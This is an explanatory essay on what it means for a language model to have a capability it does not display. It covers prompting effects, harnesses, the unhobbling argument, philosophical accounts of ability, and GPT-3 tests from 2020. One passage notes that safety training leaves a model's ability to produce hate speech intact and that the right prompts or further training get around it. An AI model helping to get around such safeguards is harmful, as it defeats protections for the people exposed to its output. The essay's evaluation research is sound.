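# What it means for a language model to have a capability it does not display

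## How a language model answers, and the claim that its abilities are held back

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue any text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training and some ordinary software around them. These models often fail a task in one setting and manage it in another. Some researchers conclude that the model had the ability all along and that something in the first setting held it back. They call such an ability a *latent capability*. Others conclude that whatever changed between the two attempts supplied the ability. The disagreement matters for safety testing, because a tester who sees a model fail at something dangerous needs to know what the failure rules out. It also matters for forecasting, because abilities that already exist might appear quickly and with few resources.

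Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They asked Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, how many students a school has if two-thirds of them take music and 834 students take music. They supplied the first word of the reply, and the model wrote the rest. When the reply began with "Answer", it was five tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gave the wrong answer, 1,002. When it began with "Okay", the model wrote 335 tokens of working and reached the correct answer, 1,251 (834 × 3/2).

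The effect also appears on a set of 500 competition problems, where starting each reply with "Okay" after a blank line raised accuracy from 42% to 78%. The word contains no arithmetic or instructions, and the prompt had already told the model to work step by step. Longer replies don't explain the gain, since some other openings produced replies about twice as long but scored lower than using no added opening. Five random words in the same position gave accuracies between 33% and 47%.

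The training data partly explains the effect of "Okay", which opened 83% of the synthetic worked solutions in the late part of Olmo's training. Wang and colleagues reran a shortened version of that training stage with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout the data. "Chicken" then led to worked solutions as well, and accuracy with that opening was 37%, compared with 2% without the edit. The word seems to work because of what usually followed it in training. Whether it gives access to something already in the model or supplies part of the solution depends on how a model produces an answer.

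### From text to an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back in. A reply is the result of doing this over and over. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the reply, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

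Each token depends on everything before it, including what the model itself has just produced. That is why a first word can matter so much. Wang and colleagues split the probability of a reply into the probability of its opening $c$ and the probability of the rest $y$ given that opening:

$$p(c,y\mid x)=p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c).$$

A model may continue well from a good opening but rarely produce that opening. On a set of practice problems, Olmo gave the "Okay" opening a probability of about 14% and the "Answer" opening about 4%. Supplying "Okay" raises the probability of that opening to 1 but doesn't change how well the model continues from it.

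The program can pick a token from these probabilities in different ways, usually controlled by a setting called the temperature, $T$. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.6 turns these into roughly 0.91 and 0.09. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token. Suppose a model gives 51% probability to an opening token that leads to a wrong answer and 49% to one that leads to the right answer. It fails every time at temperature zero but succeeds about half the time at temperature one, though the model is the same. The 42% above is likewise an average success rate, taken over 32 replies to each problem at temperature 0.6.

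The wording of the prompt also matters, sometimes in ways that have little to do with the information in it. A question that circulated online in early 2026 asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In a small pilot described in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put a 100-metre version to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of several prompts. With no added instructions, the model never recommended driving. When the prompt described the user's car and said it was parked in the driveway, the model answered correctly 6 times out of 20. When the prompt instead asked the model to set out the situation, task, action and result in order, it answered correctly 17 times. A follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports a score of 100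 out of 100 with that framework alone, but between 0% and 30% with the same framework inside the longer prompts of a working product.

Training can change the probabilities themselves. A *base model*, such as the Olmo above, has only learned to predict text. Any later training is called *post-training*. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good replies, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make high-scoring replies more probable. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Olmo's score to 75%, about what it scored without this training when its replies opened with "Okay". It also raised the probability of that opening from 14% to 65%. Versions of Olmo with fuller post-training scored 92% and 96%, though with a different prompt format.

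The last factor is the *harness*, the program around the model. The model can only emit text, but a harness can treat some of that text as commands. If the model writes `834 * 3 / 2`, the harness can run the calculation and paste 1251 into the text that the model continues from. Harnesses also store notes, open files, run code, and pass one model's output to another for criticism. When someone reports that "the model" solved a problem, the prompt, the sampling method, the post-training and the harness all contributed to the result.

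### The unhobbling argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for latent ability in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He called removing constraints on a model "unhobbling".

1. Training on text gives base models large general capabilities, which grow predictably with the computation that goes into training.
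2. The default ways of running a model keep it from applying those capabilities. Aschenbrenner compares this to making a person answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind.
3. Removing such constraints has repeatedly produced large gains, often for a small fraction of the computation that the original training took.
4. The best explanation of gains so large and so cheap is that the abilities were already there.
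5. The models of 2024 still had many constraints on them. They had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, and could not work on one problem for days.
6. So removing the remaining constraints will release general ability, and turn a chatbot into something like a remote co-worker.

Aschenbrenner doesn't state premise 4 outright, but he relies on it when he calls the capabilities "latent". Most of his evidence is for premise 3. He says that chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, improves performance on maths and reasoning problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in training computation would. On SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the tasks, and an agent harness called Devin solved 14–23%. On agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%,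 the post-trained version 20%, and a version with better post-training, tools and harness nearly 40%.

His summary of GPT-4 was that "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there". He did hedge: the co-worker would probably need a somewhat better base model, and unhobbling might not go as far as he hoped. (Critics object that a believer can blame any failure on a constraint that nobody has removed yet.)

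Researchers have applied the same reasoning to much newer models. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions like the car-wash one, each with an impossible premise hidden among numbers that suggest a calculation. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 55% of the time. The researchers then retested four of the models on questions they had failed. When the new prompt pointed out the trap, or asked only about the underlying fact, each model got more than 90% of them right. Wu and colleagues call this a failure of "elicitation, not competence", where elicitation means trying to bring out an ability that a model is thought to have.

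### The add-on as a missing part

Every gain in Aschenbrenner's list might instead have occurred because the add-on did a part of the job that the model could not do.

A calculator is the clearest case of an added part supplying an ability. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a calculator or a means of running code raised models' accuracy on basic maths by 2 to 30 points. This doesn't show that the models could already do those sums, because the calculator did them. Accuracy still collapsed as the problems grew, so the tools did not supply everything that was missing. A harness in which one model plans, another proposes solutions and a third criticises them also adds something, a division of labour that an engineer worked out. Likewise, giving long-term memory to a system that has none adds a new part rather than releasing a memory the system already had.

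Post-training fits this reading at least as well, since it changes the weights, so the model that passes the test afterwards is not quite the same model that failed it before. Aschenbrenner comes close to this reading himself when he writes, about long projects, that the model "just needs to learn a few extra skills on top", since a model that still needs to learn a skill normally doesn't have it yet.

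Prompts leave the weights unchanged, and Jo thinks the framework makes the model write down what it already has. But deciding on the goal before choosing the means is a good part of solving the car-wash problem, and the prompt told the model to do that. In all 17 successes, the model had stated the task as getting the *car* to the car wash; in the 3 failures, it had framed the task around the person. A similar objection applies to the results of Wu and colleagues, because a prompt that points out the trap does the hard part for the model. They also went back only to cases where the model had noticed the problem and complied anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, one of the four models, those were 16% of the questions; in another 60%, the model never mentioned the problem. They acknowledge in an appendix that the analysis does not by itself establish a causal claim about the model's internal knowledge.

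Even the effect of starting a reply with "Okay" can be read as giving the model an ability it otherwise lacks. The reply that began with "Okay" had 335 tokens in which to keep intermediate results, while the one that began with "Answer" had five. On this reading, the model uses its written working as a scratchpad and can't do the sum without one.

A defender of latent ability can reasonably reply that if the opening supplied the ability, it should supply it to other models too. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked on Llama-3.1-8B, a base model about the same size as Olmo. Its score stayed at or below 2% on the same maths problems under the same prompt. Much of Olmo's success with the opening must therefore depend on something in Olmo that is missing or out of reach in Llama.

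In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for the 25th name in a list of 50. It was right 21% of the time, and 97% of the time when they repeated the whole prompt. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. Models of this kind process text in one direction, so their computation at an early token cannot draw on later ones. Because the list came before the question, the model could process the list with the question in view only when the prompt was repeated. The experiment fits both the view that one-way processing constrained an ability to find the name and the view that the second pass supplied a missing step of the method.

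A more sweeping form of the rival view comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who held that language models only appear to reason, because they have met so many similar problems in training, and that no amount of scaling would change this. If he is right, there is no general ability for an add-on to release. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, written soon after Aschenbrenner's essay, sets the two arguments against each other and examines whether the apparent limits are real and, if they are, whether larger models or better harnesses would overcome them. A later edit moved towards Aschenbrenner's side after o1-preview, an OpenAI model with post-training for long reasoning, did much better on block-stacking puzzles that had defeated earlier models. That result is good evidence that such models can reason in new situations, but it doesn't show whether the post-training released that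 ability or created it.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The model can really do this" is often short for one of three claims, and people move between them without noticing.

One claim is that the model *contains* the ability. This means that a suitable input is enough for the model to do the task, without any change to its weights and without anything outside the model doing part of the work. The "Okay" result is evidence for this claim, subject to the reservation about the scratchpad.

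Another claim is that the model *could easily be given* the ability. How much more training it needs is evidence of how far it is from having the ability. A Spanish speaker could learn Portuguese quickly, but it would be odd to say that they already speak it.

The remaining claim is that *a larger system built on the model* has the ability. GPT-4 inside Devin repaired more software than GPT-4 alone, and the credit goes to the combination until someone works out how much each part contributed.

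Aschenbrenner's definition of unhobbling, "unlocking latent capabilities and giving them tools", combines two of these. This may not matter much for his forecast that AI systems will soon do the work of a remote employee. A small amount of training or a good harness would be enough for that, and showing that GPT-4 contained no such ability would not refute the forecast. But the statement that the raw intelligence is already there depends on the stronger claim about what the model contains. Once a developer has released a model's weights, other people can train it and build harnesses for it, so a safety tester may worry almost as much about an ability that is a week's training away as about one that is already present.

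Researchers can directly measure how much training a model needs by training it and counting the examples, and they can test a harness by building the system and running it. It is harder to say what evidence would show that a model contains an ability while it is failing to use it.

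## What it means to have an ability that is not being used

A pianist who is asleep, or on a train with no piano, can play the piano in one sense of "can" but not in another. Philosophers say that such a pianist has the *general ability* to play but lacks the *specific ability*, which a person has only when nothing prevents the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who has no racquet and is miles from a court. J. L. Austin's *Ifs and Cans* (1956) points out a similar ambiguity in "he could have read *Emma*", which may mean that he had the ability to read the novel, the opportunity (there was a copy in the house), or both.

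Someone who says that a model could have passed a test it failed usually means that the model has the general ability to do what the test requires. We can easily check whether a pianist who is asleep or has no piano has such an ability by waking her up or finding her a piano. With a model, it is less clear which changes let it use an ability it already has, as waking the pianist does, and which teach it a new one, as piano lessons would.

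Linguists make a related distinction, which comes from Noam Chomsky, between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of native English speakers, who occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" and lose track of long sentences. They know the rules, but attention and working memory limit how well they apply them. An English speaker who fails to understand Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself, but a test would score both kinds of failure the same way.

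### Trying, and why it isn't enough

The simplest rule for telling them apart is that a person can do X if and only if they would do X if they tried. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, trace this rule to G. E. Moore (1912) and call it "almost uncontroversially false". It still distinguishes the two pianists. The sleeper would play if she tried, since she would have to be awake to try, but the one on the train would fail.

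Austin objected that people sometimes fail at things they can do. Suppose a golfer misses a very short putt. He did try, so it's false that he would have holed it if he had tried. Yet Austin insisted that he could have holed it in those exact conditions, with no change in the wind or the grass. Austin thought we ordinarily understand an ability as something that sometimes fails to produce success, perhaps for no reason at all.

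Keith Lehrer objected in 1968 that someone can lack the ability to do something even if it is true that they would do it if they chose to. In his example, he is offered a bowl of sweets but has a pathological aversion to the small red ones, which may remind him of drops of blood. He would take a red one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose one, so he can't take it.

Romy Jaster later proposed that a person has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. This accounts for the missed putt, because a golfer who holes 95 such putts in 100 has the ability despite the miss. It doesn't obviously account for the sweets, because Lehrer may intend to take a red one only in situations where he has lost the aversion. The proposal also leaves largely open which situations count as relevant.

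### Masks and finks

Conditionals fail in similar ways for things that never try to do anything. A *disposition* is a property, such as fragility, defined by what a thing would do in certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects counterexamples to the seemingly natural claim that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

A fragile glass surrounded by packing material won't break when struck, though it is still brittle. The packing is a *mask*, which stops a disposition from showing without removing it. A *fink* changes the disposition itself at the moment of the test. Suppose a device attached to a dead wire detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before they touch. The wire would conduct if touched, even though it is dead until then. The device can also work in reverse, cutting off a live wire whenever something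 is about to touch it. In a third kind of case, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive noise when struck, and someone nearby who hates the noise tears the dish apart, so the dish breaks when struck even though it isn't fragile.

Several philosophical examples about dispositions have counterparts in the testing of language models. A filter that blocks every harmful reply is like packing that keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Fine-tuning a model to find out what it can do may be like testing a dead wire fitted with a device that makes it live when touched, since the training may install the ability the tester was looking for. A harness that sends sums to a calculator has something in common with a man who hates styrofoam and tears up a styrofoam dish whenever he hears one struck, because in both cases something else produces the result.

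David Lewis's repair for finks was to ask what would happen if the object kept its relevant internal property throughout the test. For a model, the obvious way to apply this is to hold the weights fixed. The repair doesn't help with masks, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break. Some philosophers, including Choi and Gundersen, therefore deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it has a different disposition, to break when struck *without packing*. The drawback of this answer is that two molecularly identical glasses can differ in whether they are disposed to break when struck, because one is in a box.

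### Harding and Sharadin's three requirements

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) is the fullest attempt to apply this literature to language models. They say an evaluator has to decide what would count as exercising an ability before testing for it. If the ability is adding two-digit numbers, each test item, or *query*, is a pair of numbers, and success is giving the correct sum. A prompting strategy turns the pair into text, such as "What is 23 + 34?" The prompting strategy, the sampling method and everything else outside the model are *background conditions*, like the lighting when someone inspects vases.

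They set three requirements for any account of capabilities. The first is *reliability*, meaning that the more reliably a model does a task, the stronger the evidence that it can do it. They illustrate this with UNIFORM, an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks each token from its vocabulary with equal probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one of them "57", UNIFORM answers "57" to the addition question once in 50,000 attempts on average, and has an even chance of doing so at least once in about 35,000. UNIFORM also has some chance of giving any reply that a language model has ever given, so if one success were enough, it could do anything a language model can. This is a standing worry about pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is right. How much reliability is enough depends on the ability; for producing hate speech, a single case may be worrying.

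*Competence versus performance* is the requirement that a model can have an ability without showing it. A new prompt, sampling method or way of splitting text into tokens can change a model's score without changing the underlying capability.

*Non-coincidence* rules out successes that come about in the wrong way. Their example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has seen these vases before, with labels. Or perhaps he is separating out the shabby ones, and the forgeries happen to be shabby. Real models have done both. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as looking for shared words. It did worse when the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

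### From "some conditions" to "when it tries"

Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning work with what they call the *orthodox analysis*: a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. This satisfies the first two requirements. A model that fails under one prompt still has the ability if it succeeds reliably under another.

The orthodox analysis breaks down on the requirement that success not be a coincidence. Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The answer is right, but nobody would take it as evidence that the model can add. A prompting strategy is defined as any function from queries to inputs, so one could work out each sum in advance and put the result into the instruction. A model that can only copy would then give correct sums reliably, and by the orthodox analysis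 it could add.

Their own proposal puts the old conditional back in. A model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across queries, it succeeds *if* its output is best explained by its being directed at that task. They call this "trying", for short. If $B$ stands for the background conditions and $r$ for whatever level of reliability the task calls for, the two analyses are roughly

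$$\text{orthodox:}\quad \text{for some } B,\; P(\text{success}\mid B)\ge r$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad \text{for some } B,\; P(\text{success}\mid \text{trying},\,B)\ge r.$$

The added condition removes failures as well as successes. Suppose a model refuses 90 requests out of 100, attempts the other 10 and gets 9 of them right. It succeeds on 9% of all requests but on 90% of those it attempts.

The word "trying" needs some care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term "ability" for agents, and it is doubtful whether a language model is one. Harding and Sharadin leave that question alone. They mean only that "it is adding" predicts the model's outputs, across changes to the input, better than any rival description does. So they propose a behavioural test with two conditions:

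- the output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task;
- the output stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't matter.

A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" counts as trying to add if changing 23 to 24 changes its answer and changing "+" to "plus" does not. If the prompt begins with "Whatever I ask, output 57", changing 23 to 24 makes no difference, so the first condition fails. The model is then better described as repeating the number in the instruction, which can be tested by replacing that 57 with another number and seeing whether the answer changes to match. If the instruction is instead to give a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to say 57, the second condition fails, because changing "+" to "plus" will probably produce a different number.

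A model can attempt a task in this sense and still fail. A model that always answers one too high would give 58 for 34 + 23 and 59 for 34 + 24. It is attempting to add, because its answers change with the numbers as the correct sums do, even though each answer is wrong.

The test protocol follows from the definition:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps for each.
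3. Turn every query into an input, run the model and record the output.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
5. If under some set of conditions the model reliably succeeds on the queries that remain, it has the ability. If there is no such set, it lacks it.

The last sentence of step 5 is much harder to establish than the one before it. An evaluator can find a set of conditions that works but can't try every possible set, so repeated failures only make it more likely that the ability is missing.

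### Where the model ends

Everything above depends on what "the model" refers to. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained function, which scores the possible next tokens. They treat the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the temperature, the sampling method, hidden instructions from the developer, filters and tools as background conditions, because in practice evaluators vary these things while still speaking of the same model. They call the choice largely conventional, and offer a rule of thumb that a feature that stays fixed in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. If the surrounding program chains many calls together and becomes complicated enough, they would treat the whole system as a new model.

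If a perfect filter removes every harmful reply, the model and filter together can't produce one, but the model itself still can. The filter only masks the model's general ability. The abilities of the model and filter together are *deployment-specific*, and to test them, an evaluator should vary only what users can vary, which in a web application usually means the prompt.

On this view, fine-tuning also produces a new model, because new weights make a new function. This holds even when the change is tiny, though it may seem pedantic. Harding and Sharadin point out that fine-tuning an old model is the same kind of process as training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. The two differ only in degree, so any line between them would be arbitrary.

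Fine-tuning produces a new model, so success afterward is direct evidence only about that model, though it can be indirect evidence about the original. If good performance takes very little training compared with the original training, the original model likely already had most of what the task requires. One proposed measure of how hard an ability is to bring out is the amount of computation the fine-tuning needs.

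The same account also explains safety training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a chatbot far less likely to produce hate speech. But this training is small compared with pretraining, other people can easily undo it, and the right prompts get around it. So the model has probably kept the ability to produce hate speech but become much less likely to try.

### Hard cases for the account

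If that training worked perfectly, no prompt would get the model to try. Harding and Sharadin admit that most people would then say it had lost the ability, though it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Lehrer's red sweet example raises the same problem. Vetter and Jaster discuss it using the example of a woman in a coma who would raise her arm if she tried to. They argue that, in one important sense, having an ability includes being able to start the action.

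On one revised account of ability, a person can do X if some action is *practically available* to them such that, if they tried it, they would do X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "practically available" is already a notion of ability, so the account leaves part of what it means to be able unexplained. For language models, Harding and Sharadin can measure availability as the total probability the model assigns to strings of text that would count as doing the action, which is an advantage over the human case. But under ordinary sampling nearly every string has some probability, so somebody has to decide how small a probability makes an action unavailable.

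The behavioural test for trying can also go wrong in much more ordinary cases, by discarding a model's mistakes. Suppose a model gets 60 sums out of 100 right, and its wrong answers to the other 40 change whenever the wording does. Those 40 outputs fail the second condition, so the protocol discards them as non-attempts and leaves the model with a perfect record on the remaining 60. Systematic mistakes can disappear in the same way. A model that answers "walk" to the car-wash question, and would answer the same if the car wash were a bakery, isn't responding to the feature that matters, so its output doesn't count as an attempt. Yet the model's inability may consist precisely in failing to notice that feature.

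Harding and Sharadin have a partial answer. They warn that the result gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs, and that the behavioural test is only one way of detecting an attempt. They also concede that the test can't be used where every change to the input matters, as in translation, and that deciding what best explains an output may require looking inside the model. This seems right, but it means the protocol can't be applied automatically. Readers of a report of "success when trying" need to know how many outputs were discarded.

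The freedom to choose background conditions also raises a difficulty. The requirement of trying excludes prompts that contain the answer, but not prompts that contain the method. If a prompt explains how to add in columns and carry the one, the model's answers will change with the numbers and stay the same under rewording, so the model passes. But it may not have been able to add before reading the explanation. A calculator raises a similar difficulty, because it does the whole sum but is far too simple an addition to the harness to make a new model under the rule of thumb based on complexity. One could reply that only the tokens the model itself produces are its output, so it has shown an ability to use a calculator. That reply works, but it depends on which part of the system did the sum, which has little to do with how complex the harness is.

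### Abilities with the conditions written in

A stricter approach credits abilities only to a specified system with a specified budget, rather than searching for good conditions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) partly does this, using the probability $P_\theta(q)$ that a model with weights $\theta$ solves problem $q$ within a limit on computation. The problem is effectively impossible for the model if this probability is below a tiny threshold $\epsilon$, and reliably solvable if it is above a higher threshold $\delta$. Occasional successes in between don't count as stable capability, since they may be lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, so one failed item is "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

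Whether a model has a capability can depend on whether the definition requires success in *some* conditions or in *typical* ones. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when performance, averaged over a range of prompts and questions, stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. By that standard, a model that succeeds with one special opening but fails with similar ones has at most a *latent* capability, which the paper defines as one that prompting or steering can bring out. If the model needs training, the capability is *absent*. Harding and Sharadin would say the model has the capability as long as the one opening worked reliably.

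The strict approach has the advantage of making falsifiable claims. A tester can establish in an afternoon, for example, that a particular model can't do certain sums with a particular prompt and 500 tokens of working. But this approach repeats Choi and Gundersen's answer about the packed glass, and it has the same drawback. A tester who has seen a model fail in one setting usually wants to know what it will do in others, and a list of settings and scores doesn't explain why the scores correlate.

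*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. The model had to complete a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars, who had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few passes it preferred "jars", but after more it preferred "glow sticks", the right answer. The weights and the question stayed the same. Millière and Rathkopf say that the small number of passes hid a competence. On the strict approach, the model could do the task with more passes and couldn't with fewer, and there is no further fact about what it could "really" do.

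Their reading is more natural here because the extra passes added no information about lamps, but it becomes less natural as the computation budget grows. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions", and they don't say how much computation ideal conditions include. Even UNIFORM will write a correct proof given enough attempts, though someone else will have to identify it.

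### Fair comparisons

Psychologists have long had to interpret failures in creatures they can't question. In experiments, babies stared measurably longer at objects that seemed to float without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. Babies still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone compares this with the case of Nim, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught American Sign Language in case only the shape of the vocal tract was keeping chimpanzees from talking. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he still failed after the researchers had removed a plausible obstacle, it became more reasonable to conclude that the competence was missing.

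Firestone thinks comparisons between humans and machines need the same care, and suggests three ways to make them fairer: putting human-like limits on the machine, putting machine-like limits on the human, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Harding and Sharadin apply the idea to comparisons between models. They criticise HELM, a large evaluation project, for using the same prompts with every model, because a prompt that suits one may handicap another. They would test each model under the conditions in which it does best, as long as it is trying to do the task.

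Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly. Critics readily question whether a model that succeeds has the competence, but they seldom ask whether a model that fails did so for some other reason than lacking it. Millière and Rathkopf also object to treating a method as fake because humans don't use it. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, however strange the procedure, whereas one that looks up memorised sums can't.

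They use a causal test to decide whether an obstacle is merely in the way. A model lacks the competence if its failure comes from the same parts and operations that explain its successes. A failure with any other cause is *auxiliary*. They apply this test to a dispute about analogies between strings of letters. Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE; what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet and took the models' worse performance as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. If so, the failure shows that the models can't count well, and they may still be able to reason by analogy.

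One can test this kind of reply by doing the step that supposedly holds the model back. For tasks that depend on earlier steps, *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures how often a model succeeds unaided ("natural" capability), when given correct answers to the earlier steps ("intrinsic" capability), and when given wrong ones ("resilience"). A large gap between the first two numbers shows that the trouble is in the earlier steps. But the higher number measures a narrower ability than doing the whole task. Someone who can solve the shuffled puzzles only after another person has done the counting can't yet solve them alone.

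In one small case, researchers could look at the obstacle directly. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on addition that wraps round, as on a clock face, and found that it had formed a general procedure while answers it had memorised earlier were still interfering. It reached its full score on new sums only after further training had removed the memorised answers. Those answers look very much like a mask, though philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be part of the thing it masks. The case also makes it harder to draw a clean line between removing an obstacle and adding an ability, because more training removed the obstacle.

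## GPT-3 in 2020: failures that a different prompt reversed

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor. Users could often get it to do a new task just by describing the task or putting a few examples in the prompt. Within weeks, people were publishing lists of things it couldn't do, and others were getting it to do some of them.

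In July the software engineer Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He used OpenAI's suggested prompt for question answering, which consists of five ordinary factual questions and their answers. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but it also answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Asked what number comes before 10,000, it answered "Nine thousand and ninety-nine". When Lacker described putting a pencil in a box with two shoes and then taking out one shoe, GPT-3 answered that a shoe was left and omitted the pencil. It wrote correct code for reversing a list, but when he gave it a list of numbers to reverse, it put them in the wrong order.

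Lacker warned that all of these results came from a single prompt with no examples of nonsense questions, and that GPT-3 did better when the prompt included similar problems with their solutions.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, were much harsher. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they argued that the model stitches together bits of text without understanding what they describe. They gave GPT-3 the beginnings of short stories to continue. In one, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half and removing the top half.

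OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had first tried the test stories on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game running on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it continued sensibly.

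The list is more informative than the totals because Summers-Stay ran nearly every story at both temperature zero and 0.7. GPT-3's answer about sawing the door came from temperature zero. At 0.7, it wrote that you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, GPT-3 did better at temperature zero, where it gave the reasonable continuation that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. At 0.7, it switched to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. The magazine article printed the failure in both cases, though it linked to the full list.

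### Gwern's reply

In *GPT-3* (2020), the best-known defence of the model, the essayist Gwern Branwen blamed most reported failures on the testers and wrote that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A commenter quoted this on 18 July in a MetaFilter thread, *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020). Gwern compared testing GPT-3 to giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the tester. It's very easy to do badly on such a test, but hard to do well by accident.

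Some of Gwern's evidence came from changing prompts. Writing large numbers with commas greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic because the commas changed how the tokenizer split the digits. OpenAI's paper had reported a score below chance on the Word in Context benchmark, but better prompting raised it above 70%.

For a question with one right answer, Gwern recommended sampling at a low temperature or, better, generating twenty completions at a high temperature and keeping the one the model assigned the highest total probability. In the comments on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3*, Gwern said that some of the failures then circulating came from a bad prompt at temperature zero, and that ranked samples would almost always have been right.

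Gwern also emphasized that GPT-3 solved about half of the problems that AI Dungeon had failed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if continuations are partly random and someone keeps only the stories that went wrong, some will go right on the next run even if the system hasn't changed. AI Dungeon did differ from plain GPT-3 in its training and hidden instructions, but the comparison can't separate the effect of those differences from luck.

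Marcus and Davis anticipated this kind of reply. They reworded the grape juice story as a question, explaining that some actions have serious consequences while others are fine, and offering two answers, dangerous or safe. GPT-3 chose "safe". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice about what is safe to drink, but a weak reason to deny that it had the relevant knowledge, because a model can have an ability that is hard to elicit.

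### "Yo be real"

Lacker's nonsense questions make a better test case because several people followed them up. Every question in his prompt had a straight answer, so nothing in it suggested that "that makes no sense" was an acceptable reply. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added two examples and an introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected questions like the one about bonks.

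Arram Sabeti tested the idea more thoroughly in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. Under Cammarata's prompt, "yo" had a probability of about 36% as the first token of the reply to the bonks question. The next most likely token, "A", had 17.5% and led to "A quoit has two bonks." The nonsensical answer was still quite probable, but it did not appear at temperature zero. With more examples in the prompt, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven it wrongly rejected were unanswerable in practice, such as a request for Larry Page's Gmail password.

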